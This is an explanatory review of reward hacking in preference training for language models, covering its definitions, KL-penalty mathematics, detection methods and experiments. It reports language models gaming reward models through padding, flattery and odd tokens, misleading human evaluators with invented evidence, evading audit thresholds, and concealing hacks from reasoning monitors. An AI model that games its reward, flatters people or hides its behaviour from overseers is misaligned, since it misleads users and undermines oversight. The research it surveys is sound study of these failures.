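# Reward hacking mitigation and output quality in RLHF for language models

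## What is reward hacking in preference training, and why might preventing it cost quality?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which one they would prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Developers use RLHF for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or tact. Its best-known weakness is reward hacking, in which the language model learns to produce responses that score well but aren't good. Developers have several ways to limit reward hacking, but all of them interfere with training, so they may also limit real improvement.

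### From demonstrations to a trained policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions to create InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, using about 13,000 prompts. This produced the reference model, from which later training starts. Contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and each ranking yielded a set of pairwise preferences.

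The reward model learns from those pairs. It takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs one number, $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects the scores to people's choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A response that scores one point higher than the other response should win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher should win 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability that the formula gives to the labelers' actual choices. The formula uses only differences in score, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predicted probabilities.

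Last comes the policy, which is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. It begins as a copy of the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term, the KL penalty, grows with the policy's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference model, a measure of how much the two distributions differ. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength.

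Most of this training uses one of two algorithms, and both rely on the advantage, which is how much better a token (a word or piece of a word) or a whole response scores than the policy's average at that point. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which raises the probability of choices with positive advantage and lowers the rest. PPO gives no credit for changing a probability by more than a set fraction (20%, say) in one round of updates. It estimates the advantage using a value function, usually a second network about as large as the policy, which predicts the reward to expect from a given point. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which replaces the value function with a group of sampled responses to the same prompt. Each response's advantage is its reward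 minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

Basic GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it reinforces a needless paragraph at the end of a good answer as much as the answer itself.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the need for a separate reward model. The objective above has a known best solution, in which each response's probability equals its probability under the reference model multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescaled. Solving that equation for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. Direct preference optimization (DPO) can therefore train the policy directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response and lowering that of the rejected one. The policy still contains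 an implicit reward, along with its errors, and Lambert notes in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such methods remain prone to over-optimisation.

### When score and quality part ways

The proxy reward is the score that training maximises. It only approximates the true reward, which is the quality people want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal account of how the two diverge. In its example, an owner values three clean rooms equally but rewards a cleaning robot only for the attic. Cleaning just the attic then scores higher on the proxy than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. The paper calls a proxy hackable if the two rewards rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. It proves that, over all stochastic policies,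 every proxy is hackable except in the trivial cases where the two rewards order all policies alike or one of them is constant.

By that standard no practical reward model is safe, so the definition is too strict for comparing remedies. Laidlaw and colleagues argued in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) that a definition should cover only proxies that were reasonable to begin with, and should set a threshold of true reward. Under their threshold, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates, hacking has occurred if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference model. That misses a policy that improved a great deal and then lost half of the gain. A broader definition is better for comparing remedies. Reward hacking then means raising the proxy reward in ways that leave the true reward unchanged or lower it.

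Two familiar forms of reward hacking are padding, where answers grow longer because longer answers tend to score higher, and flattery, where the policy agrees with the user whatever the user has said. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) found odder exploits when they trained one model to counsel patients and another to write short stories, each against a reward model built from human preferences. The share of the counselling model's replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A single "Okay" does no harm, but the reward model scored one reply at a time, so its scores did not measure the repetition that made it a fault.

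Overoptimisation is a narrower term than reward hacking. It refers to the stage of training when the proxy reward still rises but the true reward falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it by using a large reward model in place of human judgement. The scores from this model rose, peaked and then declined as training went on. Hacking can begin well before the peak. For example, a policy is already hacking if its answers gain padding along with useful detail, even if they are still improving on balance.

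### Why a fitted reward model has errors

Preference labels are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and that reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside the training group with about 70% accuracy. Some of the models' errors reflect genuine disagreement between people, which no model could predict.

Even clean labels would not determine a single reward function, because many different functions explain the same set of preferences, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution*. More comparisons of the same kind do not remove the ambiguity. If the better answers in the data also happen to be longer, a reward model that credits length fits about as well as one that credits content, but the two would score a long, empty answer differently.

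Optimisation produces the long, empty answers. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were between responses from models fine-tuned on demonstrations, so the reward model's training data included little of what a heavily optimised policy writes. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how strong optimisation pushes a policy towards kinds of responses that the reward model's training data barely covered, where surface features dominate the score. Random errors in the reward model also contribute, even if they average to zero across all responses, because training towards high scores favours the responses that the reward model happens to overrate.

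More data helps, slowly. Gao and colleagues saw almost no improvement over chance below about 2,000 comparisons, and less overoptimisation as the data grew from there. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a ceiling on the gain in true reward that $M$ comparisons can support:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

In this formula, $\sigma$ is the spread of true reward among responses (not the logistic function above), $K$ is how far the policy may diverge from the reference model, and $p$ is the share of all responses relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because $M$ comparisons mention at most $2M$ responses and contain no information about any others, and the expected best of $n$ normally distributed values grows only with the square root of $\log n$. If every response were relevant to every prompt,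 going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the ceiling by about 38%. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference model can still raise the proxy reward, but not the ceiling on true reward.

The derivation treats each response's quality as independent of every other's. This is a crude assumption, since a real reward model generalises from one answer to similar ones. Aouad and colleagues report that the predicted shape still fit with an $R^2$ between 97% and 99% when proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from the preferences of a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

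Better reward models still have this problem. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the top scorer on a standard benchmark, and found biases involving length, flattery and overconfidence. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated without a hedge. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average.

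### Why a remedy can cost quality

Gao and colleagues work through a simple model that makes the trade-off visible. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among responses with proxy score $s$, the expected true quality is then

$$s \cdot \frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(noise)}}$$

If the variance of quality is three times that of noise, each point of proxy reward brings three quarters of a point of true reward. A remedy that holds the policy back so that it gains half as much proxy reward also halves the gain in quality, because it reduces exploits and real improvements by the same proportion. A remedy that removes noise without affecting quality increases the true reward gained per point of proxy reward.

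In this model true quality never falls as the score rises, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it did, so either the errors don't behave as the model assumes or other mechanisms are at work. Once true quality has peaked, each further step makes the responses worse, so holding the policy back improves quality. Whether a blunt restraint lowers quality therefore depends on how far training would have gone without it. A developer who would have stopped early loses quality by using one.

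Selective remedies avoid this problem only if they can separate exploits from improvements, and often the same feature can be either. A longer answer, for example, may be padded or more complete. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models penalised verbosity after their makers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length. On school mathematics problems, this overcorrection could lead the models to prefer a shorter wrong solution to a correct but wordy one.

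Penalizing one exploit can also push a model toward another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for each token in a response. Responses became shorter, as intended, but also more confident in tone and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Multiple-choice accuracy held steady. Runs without the penalty showed no change in confidence or in open-ended accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. They distinguish it from overcorrection, where true reward falls without a new exploit replacing the old one, and from success, where true reward rises and nothing else changes.

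Mitigating reward hacking can improve output quality. Baldo and colleagues had a judge model deduct points for specific exploits as they appeared in training, and the counselling model finished at 3.80 on an outside benchmark, against 3.37 without the deductions. The unpenalised run never scored above 3.69, so stopping it early could not have matched this result.

### Where developers can intervene

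Developers can act against reward hacking at five points in the training pipeline. The KL penalty limits how far the policy may move from the reference model. Token-level methods weaken the push towards any single token that receives too much reward. Other methods favour flat optima, where small changes to the model's parameters hardly alter the reward, on the theory that exploits occur at narrow peaks. Developers can also correct the reward itself, by retraining the reward model or subtracting a known bias from its score. Or they can leave the reward model unchanged and have a judge, usually another language model, read responses during training and penalise the behaviours it flags.

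These methods differ in how much they require us to know about the exploit. The KL penalty requires no description of it, and penalizes useful and harmful changes at the same rate. A judge's penalty targets a named behaviour and can leave everything else alone, but the judge can flag that behaviour only once it appears in the policy's output. By the arithmetic above, the KL penalty should reduce quality more for each exploit it prevents, at least before the peak. The substitution result is a reason to doubt that the judge's penalty always does better.

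### Why the question is live in 2026

In mathematics and code, developers have largely moved to rewards that a program can check, such as a correct final answer or a passing test. Baldo and colleagues say these rewards are now standard because they sustain much longer training than a preference model can. They are still imperfect, since a correct answer can follow from bad reasoning, but they don't require predicting what a labeler would prefer.

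Counselling, creative writing and general advice have no such check. One substitute is a rubric, a written list of criteria that a judge model applies, but it rewards only what its writers thought to include. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which even psychiatrists agreed poorly when they rated model responses with a shared, calibrated rubric. Training for these tasks therefore still uses learned preferences, including their errors. Baldo and colleagues added some 15,000 preference pairs aimed at the exploits they had found to the original 30,000 or so, and trained a new reward model on the combined set. The counselling benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the exploits were new.

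## How can anyone tell that a model is hacking its reward?

The proxy reward rises whether a policy is improving or hacking, so telling the two apart requires a second measurement. Human evaluation can provide one, but it is slow and expensive, and some hacks fool people too. Researchers mostly rely on cheaper measurements, each of which misses some hacks.

### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how true reward changes over training, which required far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people. They instead used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the true reward. They used this gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels and kept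 the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score, which they did not use in the optimisation.

They optimised either by reinforcement learning (RL) with PPO or by best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy itself alone. It draws $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold scores followed two curves:

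$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Both curves start at zero, and each has its own fitted values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A large $\alpha$ means that quality rises quickly at first, and a large $\beta$ means that the gains soon erode. The best-of-$n$ curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The RL curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, so its decline is more gradual. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then predicted the results at 60,000.

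The gold score rises at first because the proxy is usually right about responses like those in its training data. It falls later because optimisation moves the policy's responses away from that data. Gao and colleagues think this shift accounts for most of $\beta$, which shrank steadily as they made the proxy larger.

The curves can't be used to compare methods at equal KL divergence, because RL moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-$n$ did for the same gain, and some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either reward. A more serious limit is that the gold model's scores are treated as true quality. If the gold model scores flattery too highly, the proxies trained on it will too, and both scores will rise as the policy becomes more flattering.

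Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, reduced this risk by averaging two gold models, one built on Qwen3 and the other on Llama 3.1. They also checked the result against judges from an unrelated family, Gemma 4, which agreed with it on about 86% of test pairs. They trained policies of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and calculated the share of the proxy gain that the gold models did not confirm:

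$$1 - \frac{\text{gain in gold score}}{\text{gain in proxy score}}$$

Both gains are measured in standard deviations. After 600 training steps, this share was between 41% and 66%, depending on the policy and the proxy. Yet the gold score hardly fell. It levelled off while the proxy score kept rising, so a developer who waited for the gold score to drop would not have noticed a problem. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues had left out of most of their runs.

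### Benchmarks outside the training loop

A gold model can score only the responses that the prompts elicit. An outside benchmark, such as the counselling test on which Baldo and colleagues saw scores rise and then fall, can measure things those prompts don't cover.

Wang and colleagues had trained on general-purpose prompts, so they also tested their policies on 300 factual questions and 300 questions about studies, laws and companies that don't exist. Their Llama policy answered 35% of the factual questions correctly before RL. After training against a Llama-based proxy, it answered 2% correctly and left 98% unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up instead. The two policies trained against a Qwen-based proxy lost only five or six points of accuracy, but they invented details about the nonexistent items at least 97% of the time, up from 83% for one policy and 95% for the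 other.

The gold models could detect at least some factual errors, since they gave much lower scores to answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion. But the general prompts rarely included wrong suggestions, so the gold score on those prompts barely reflected the damage.

A drop on a benchmark doesn't prove hacking, since training for one skill can erode another. Here, the comparison between proxy reward models shows that hacking occurred. The Qwen policy left 10% of factual questions unanswered after training against the Qwen-based proxy and 67% after training against the Llama-based one. The prompts and training settings were the same, so the difference must have come from the reward model.

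### Win rates with length removed

For the many tasks that have no answer key, developers often report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge picks a model's response over a fixed alternative. In AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The judge tends to pick longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) prompted the baseline model to be concise, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers fell from 50% to 22.9%. When they prompted it to give as much detail as possible, the rate rose to 64.3%.

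Their correction estimates what the win rate would have been if both models had written answers of equal length. A logistic regression predicts the judge's choices from three terms:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi\,\tanh(\Delta/s)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

The $\theta$ values represent the general strength of the model $m$ and the baseline $b$. $\Delta$ is the difference in length between their answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\phi$ is how strongly length affects the judge's preference. The tanh function levels off, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from extra length. The last term accounts for instructions that are harder for one model than for the other, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$. After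 fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probability over all the instructions.

Suppose two models are equally good, the instruction term is zero, and $\phi$ is 1. If one model's answer is one standard deviation longer, the regression gives it a 68% chance of winning. Without the length term, the chance is 50%.

The correction narrowed the baseline model's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. Open models trained with RLHF lost the most places in AlpacaEval's rankings, as one would expect if their training had exploited the judge's bias towards length.

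A developer could game the length-corrected score by cutting short the answers that a model does badly on. The regression would then attribute those losses to length and remove their effect from the score. Dubois and colleagues added a weak penalty on the length coefficient $\phi$ to prevent this. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's corrected win rate still varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed.

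The regression also corrects only for length. In the runs by Wang and colleagues, length accounted for an estimated 14% to 30% of the proxy gain that did not appear in the gold models' scores, so correcting for it would have left most of the hacking in the score.

### Counting exploits

A more direct approach is to define an exploit and count it. The hacking rate is the share of responses to a stated set of prompts in which a stated detector finds the exploit. If the exploit is opening a reply with "Okay", the detector can be a line of code. Anyone can run this count on a published model, even without access to its reward model. Wang and colleagues measured how often three open models, Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, used structured formatting at successive training stages. The prevalence rose by 15 to 24 percentage points during preference training, then stayed flat while the models trained on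 rewards that a program could check.

Counting exploits requires knowing which features to look for, and some, such as the word "galactic" in short stories, are hard to guess in advance. To find candidates, Wang and colleagues collected 228 pairs of responses that the gold models scored about equally and the proxy scored very differently. A judge model described how the two responses in each pair differed, and the team grouped the descriptions into 25 categories. Concluding summaries appeared mainly in the responses that the proxy overrated, which made them look like an exploit. But when the team deleted the summaries and scored the responses again, they found that the summaries had usually added more to the gold models' scores than to the proxy's, so it would have been wrong to count every summary as a hack.

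The team wrote eight deletion rules of this kind, for features such as formatting, disclaimers and lists of resources. Together, the rules accounted for between 6% and 30% of the unconfirmed proxy gain under RL. Finding few known exploits in a policy's outputs is therefore weak evidence that the policy isn't hacking.

Some exploits are too subtle for a rule to catch, so researchers use judge models to spot them. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and counts how often AI agents take them, used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as judges. The two agreed on 93.6% of runs. Human annotators then reviewed a small set weighted towards difficult cases. The judges had agreed on 23 of these, and the human verdict matched theirs in 18. The judges are probably more accurate on ordinary cases, but even judges that agree often can make the same errors.

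### Matched pairs of good and hacked responses

Developers can also test a reward model before training any policy against it. They give it a good response and a hacked version of it, and check which one scores higher. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 such pairs, and uses it to test a method of editing reward models.

Of these pairs, 784 concern law, policy and compliance. Two New York attorneys wrote or revised the questions and the good answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to introduce one flaw, and three law students reviewed the results. The flaws include invented authority, missing steps in an argument and deleted caveats. The hacked answers average only 1% longer than the good ones, so a bias towards length can't explain much of a reward model's failure. The other 419 pairs come from an existing benchmark, LLMBar, and contain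 answers that are off-topic, or polished but wrong.

Liu and colleagues tested eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. On average, the models preferred the good response in 68% to 84% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%, but some did far worse on some kinds of pairs. One 3-billion-parameter model preferred the good response in 74% of pairs overall but only 21% when the hacked version had lost its caveats. Larger models weren't reliably better. The 20-billion-parameter model averaged 80%, below a 3-billion-parameter model at 83%.

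A failure on matched pairs reveals a weakness that training could exploit, but training may not exploit it. The proxies that Wang and colleagues trained gave similar scores to answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion and answers that didn't, and RL against those proxies left the policies about as suggestible as before. But the Qwen-based proxy scored invented details higher than honest uncertainty, and policies trained against it invented more. If this pattern is general, a reward model that picks the good response 50% of the time is less of a worry than one that picks it 20% of the time, because a reward model that doesn't favor either response doesn't push the policy toward the bad one.

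### When people approve of wrong answers

These instruments all stand in for human judgement, which can go wrong in the same way. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed this with models of about 7 billion parameters, which they trained to answer questions about long passages and to solve programming problems. Both tasks had known answers. For one set of question-answering runs, the reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer and its supporting argument, or ten minutes to judge a program.

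*The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that after a model was trained on the Chatbot Arena reward, evaluators approved 9.4 percentage points more of its answers, while its true accuracy fell by 1.8 points. Evaluators accepted 70.2% of wrong answers, up from 46.7%. On programming tasks, approval rose by 14.3 points, again with little change in correctness.

The trained question-answering model backed wrong answers with convincing invented evidence. Its arguments were also consistent, whereas before training it had sometimes begun by defending one option and ended by defending the other. The trained programming model's wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test that the evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on programs written before training, so lack of effort doesn't explain their errors. When Wen and colleagues trained models directly on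 correctness, accuracy improved and the models misled evaluators far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

These were small models by current standards, and evaluators with more time might have caught more of the errors, but later work supports the same conclusion. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of responses received the top rating after RLHF, a 48% increase. On one of its benchmarks, the same training increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). Lambert cites a case of flattery in a widely used product, OpenAI's GPT-4o. After an April 2025 update, the model told a user who felt like both a "god" and a "prophet" that this was "incredibly powerful".

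### Judges that share the reward model's biases

Replacing the human evaluator with a judge model removes the time limit, but the judge may make the same mistakes as the reward model. If both overrate confident answers, a policy that becomes more confident will appear to improve by both measures. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that when a judge also supplies the training reward, policies may learn to exploit its biases. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that agreement between a judge and the model it evaluates does not automatically count as independent verification, partly because judges favour text that is familiar to them.

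Wang and colleagues found that proxies built on the same family of pretrained models as the policy overrated its responses by 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations relative to proxies from other families. This gap existed before optimisation and barely grew with it. A constant bias largely cancels out when a developer compares two versions of one policy, but it can distort a comparison between policies from different families.

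Using a judge from another model family doesn't help with biases that all families share. One of these may be the preference for confident answers, which Fein and colleagues found in every reward model they tested.

### When training acts on the measurement

A method for detecting reward hacking becomes less reliable once training penalises what it detects. Wang and colleagues audited some responses during training, replacing the proxy score with the gold score and subtracting a penalty if the proxy score was too far above the gold score. In one version, they audited every response that one proxy scored much higher than another proxy did. A small excess of responses then appeared just below the audit threshold, which they treat as a first sign that policies learn to evade a predictable rule.

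A penalty can lower the measured hacking rate without reducing the amount of hacking. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in which a small experimental training run put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Mentions of hacking fell by 61% over the run, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

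## What does keeping the model close to its starting point gain and lose?

Most RLHF training includes a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the policy moves away from the reference model. The reward model was trained on responses similar to the reference model's, so its scores should be most reliable for responses like those. A policy that stays close should encounter fewer of the reward model's errors, but it also has less room to improve.

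### What the penalty does to each response

For a single prompt $x$, the penalised objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Training software usually applies the penalty to each token, while the reward model's score normally comes only at the end of the response. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty for a token as $\beta$ times the logarithm of a ratio, the token's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. If the policy has raised a token's probability from 10% to 40%, the penalty for choosing that token is $\beta \log 4$, or about $1.4\beta$. If the policy has made a token less likely, the penalty is negative and adds to the reward. The total penalty for a response, averaged over the policy's own responses, equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence.

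The best policy under this objective has a simple form. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this for $r$ in the objective leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

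The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes $\pi^*$ as the reference model tilted towards high-reward responses.

Dividing the optimum's probability for one response by its probability for another removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(r(y_1) - r(y_2))/\beta}$$

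*GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion models (used in most image generators), uses this ratio to explain how reward hacking can persist despite the penalty. If the proxy reward ranks a worse response above a better one, the optimum shifts probability to the worse one, and the shift grows exponentially with the scoring error. At $\beta = 0.5$, overrating a response by one point multiplies its odds relative to any other response by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

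### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The reference model gives a vague answer with probability 0.60, a useful answer with probability 0.39 and an exploit with probability 0.01. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 3, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1.

At $\beta = 1.5$, the formula multiplies the three probabilities by $1$, $e^{0.67}$ and $e^{2}$, which gives weights of 0.60, 0.76 and 0.07. Dividing by their sum, 1.43, gives probabilities of 42%, 53% and 5%, and a mean true reward of 0.53 − 0.05 = 0.48. The table shows the results for other values of $\beta$. Its last column shows what the mean true reward would be if the exploit were impossible.

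| $\beta$ | Useful answer | Exploit | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | Mean true reward without the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 39% | 1% | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 50% | 3% | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 1.5 | 53% | 5% | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 57% | 11% | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 54% | 1.99 | −0.15 | 0.83 |

The best result at any value of $\beta$ is 0.48, which is 0.10 above the reference model. With the exploit ruled out, a weak penalty of 0.5 reaches 0.83. The penalty limits both the harm and the gain because the same $\beta$ applies to the exploit and the useful answer. A $\beta$ that holds the exploit to 5% also leaves the vague answer at 42%.

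Mean true reward is the same at $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, but the exploit is three times as common at $\beta = 1$. A developer who tracked only mean true reward would see no reason to prefer either setting.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) argue in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that staying near a reference policy can suppress valuable improvement and does not settle what the training objective should be.

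### What the penalty did in experiments

Gao and colleagues varied the penalty in one set of runs, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, as measured by KL divergence. A larger penalty made the score settle sooner but didn't raise it at a given divergence, as would be expected if the penalty steered the policy towards real improvements. They compare the effect of a larger penalty to stopping training early.

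At any given divergence, policies trained with the penalty had higher proxy scores than those trained without it but no higher gold scores, so the gap between the two scores was wider. This would be expected if the penalty makes the policy use its limited divergence on whatever raises the proxy reward most. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from its own recent version. This seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty did, though Gao and colleagues don't know why.

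*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result with newer models. Llama-3.1-8B was trained against a judge built on Qwen3-14B, with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Evaluation with a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, showed similar hacking at every weight. An infinite penalty would return the reference model, so a large enough one must prevent hacking. These weights may have been too small relative to the training judge's scores.

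The KL penalty can prevent the true reward from collapsing. In *Correlated Proxies*, a large reward model supplied the true reward for an RLHF experiment. The reference model scored 16.37, a policy trained with no penalty fell to 9.16, and one trained with the best KL coefficient reached 16.81. The penalty therefore avoided a loss of about 7 points and allowed a gain of about 0.4, which had a standard deviation of 0.27 across random seeds. These results don't contradict Gao and colleagues, because stopping the unpenalised run early might have avoided the same loss.

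In *ODIN* (2024), a study of padding, a larger KL weight stopped responses from growing too long, but it also kept the policy closer to the reference model and worsened its score in comparisons with other responses.

The penalty can preserve hacks that training would have removed. The ratio formula implies that two responses with the same reward keep the relative odds they had under the reference model. If a checker accepts both correct answers and hacks, the penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model's mix of the two. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a setting where training without a strong penalty shifted that mix towards correct answers. Raising $\beta$ to 0.3 cancelled the shift and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. In such cases, the penalty helps only if the reference model's mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach.

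Choosing a good reference model therefore matters as much as choosing $\beta$. Developers can also replace the reference model with the current policy during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that $k$ rounds of this should, in theory, have the same optimum as dividing $\beta$ by $k$.

### When errors have heavy tails

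The penalty fails in the three-response example because the response with the highest proxy reward is also the worst. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) identifies another way it can fail, in which a policy gets arbitrarily high proxy reward while barely moving from the reference model.

They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. Their result depends on how often the reference model produces extreme values. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

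$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx} \Pr(U > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and the normal distribution is light-tailed.

The proof constructs the bad policy. Choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of all responses that score above it to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. Each of these responses scores at least $t$, so together they add about $c$ or more to the mean. The divergence this requires is roughly

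$$\frac{c}{t} \log \frac{c/t}{\Pr(U > t)}$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks to zero as the threshold rises, but the gain in proxy reward doesn't shrink.

Suppose the reference model exceeds a proxy reward of $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, so it exceeds 1,000 once in a billion responses. A policy that exceeds 1,000 in 0.5% of its responses gains at least 5 points of mean proxy reward, with a divergence of about 0.07. A policy that exceeds a million in five responses per million also gains at least 5 points, with a divergence of about 0.00014. If this probability were $e^{-t}$ instead, the first policy's divergence would be about 5, and raising the threshold for the same gain would not reduce it.

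The second policy behaves like the reference model except in a few responses per million. If the true reward is light-tailed, those few responses can't change its mean much, so the policy gets an excellent proxy reward while its quality stays almost exactly the same as the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

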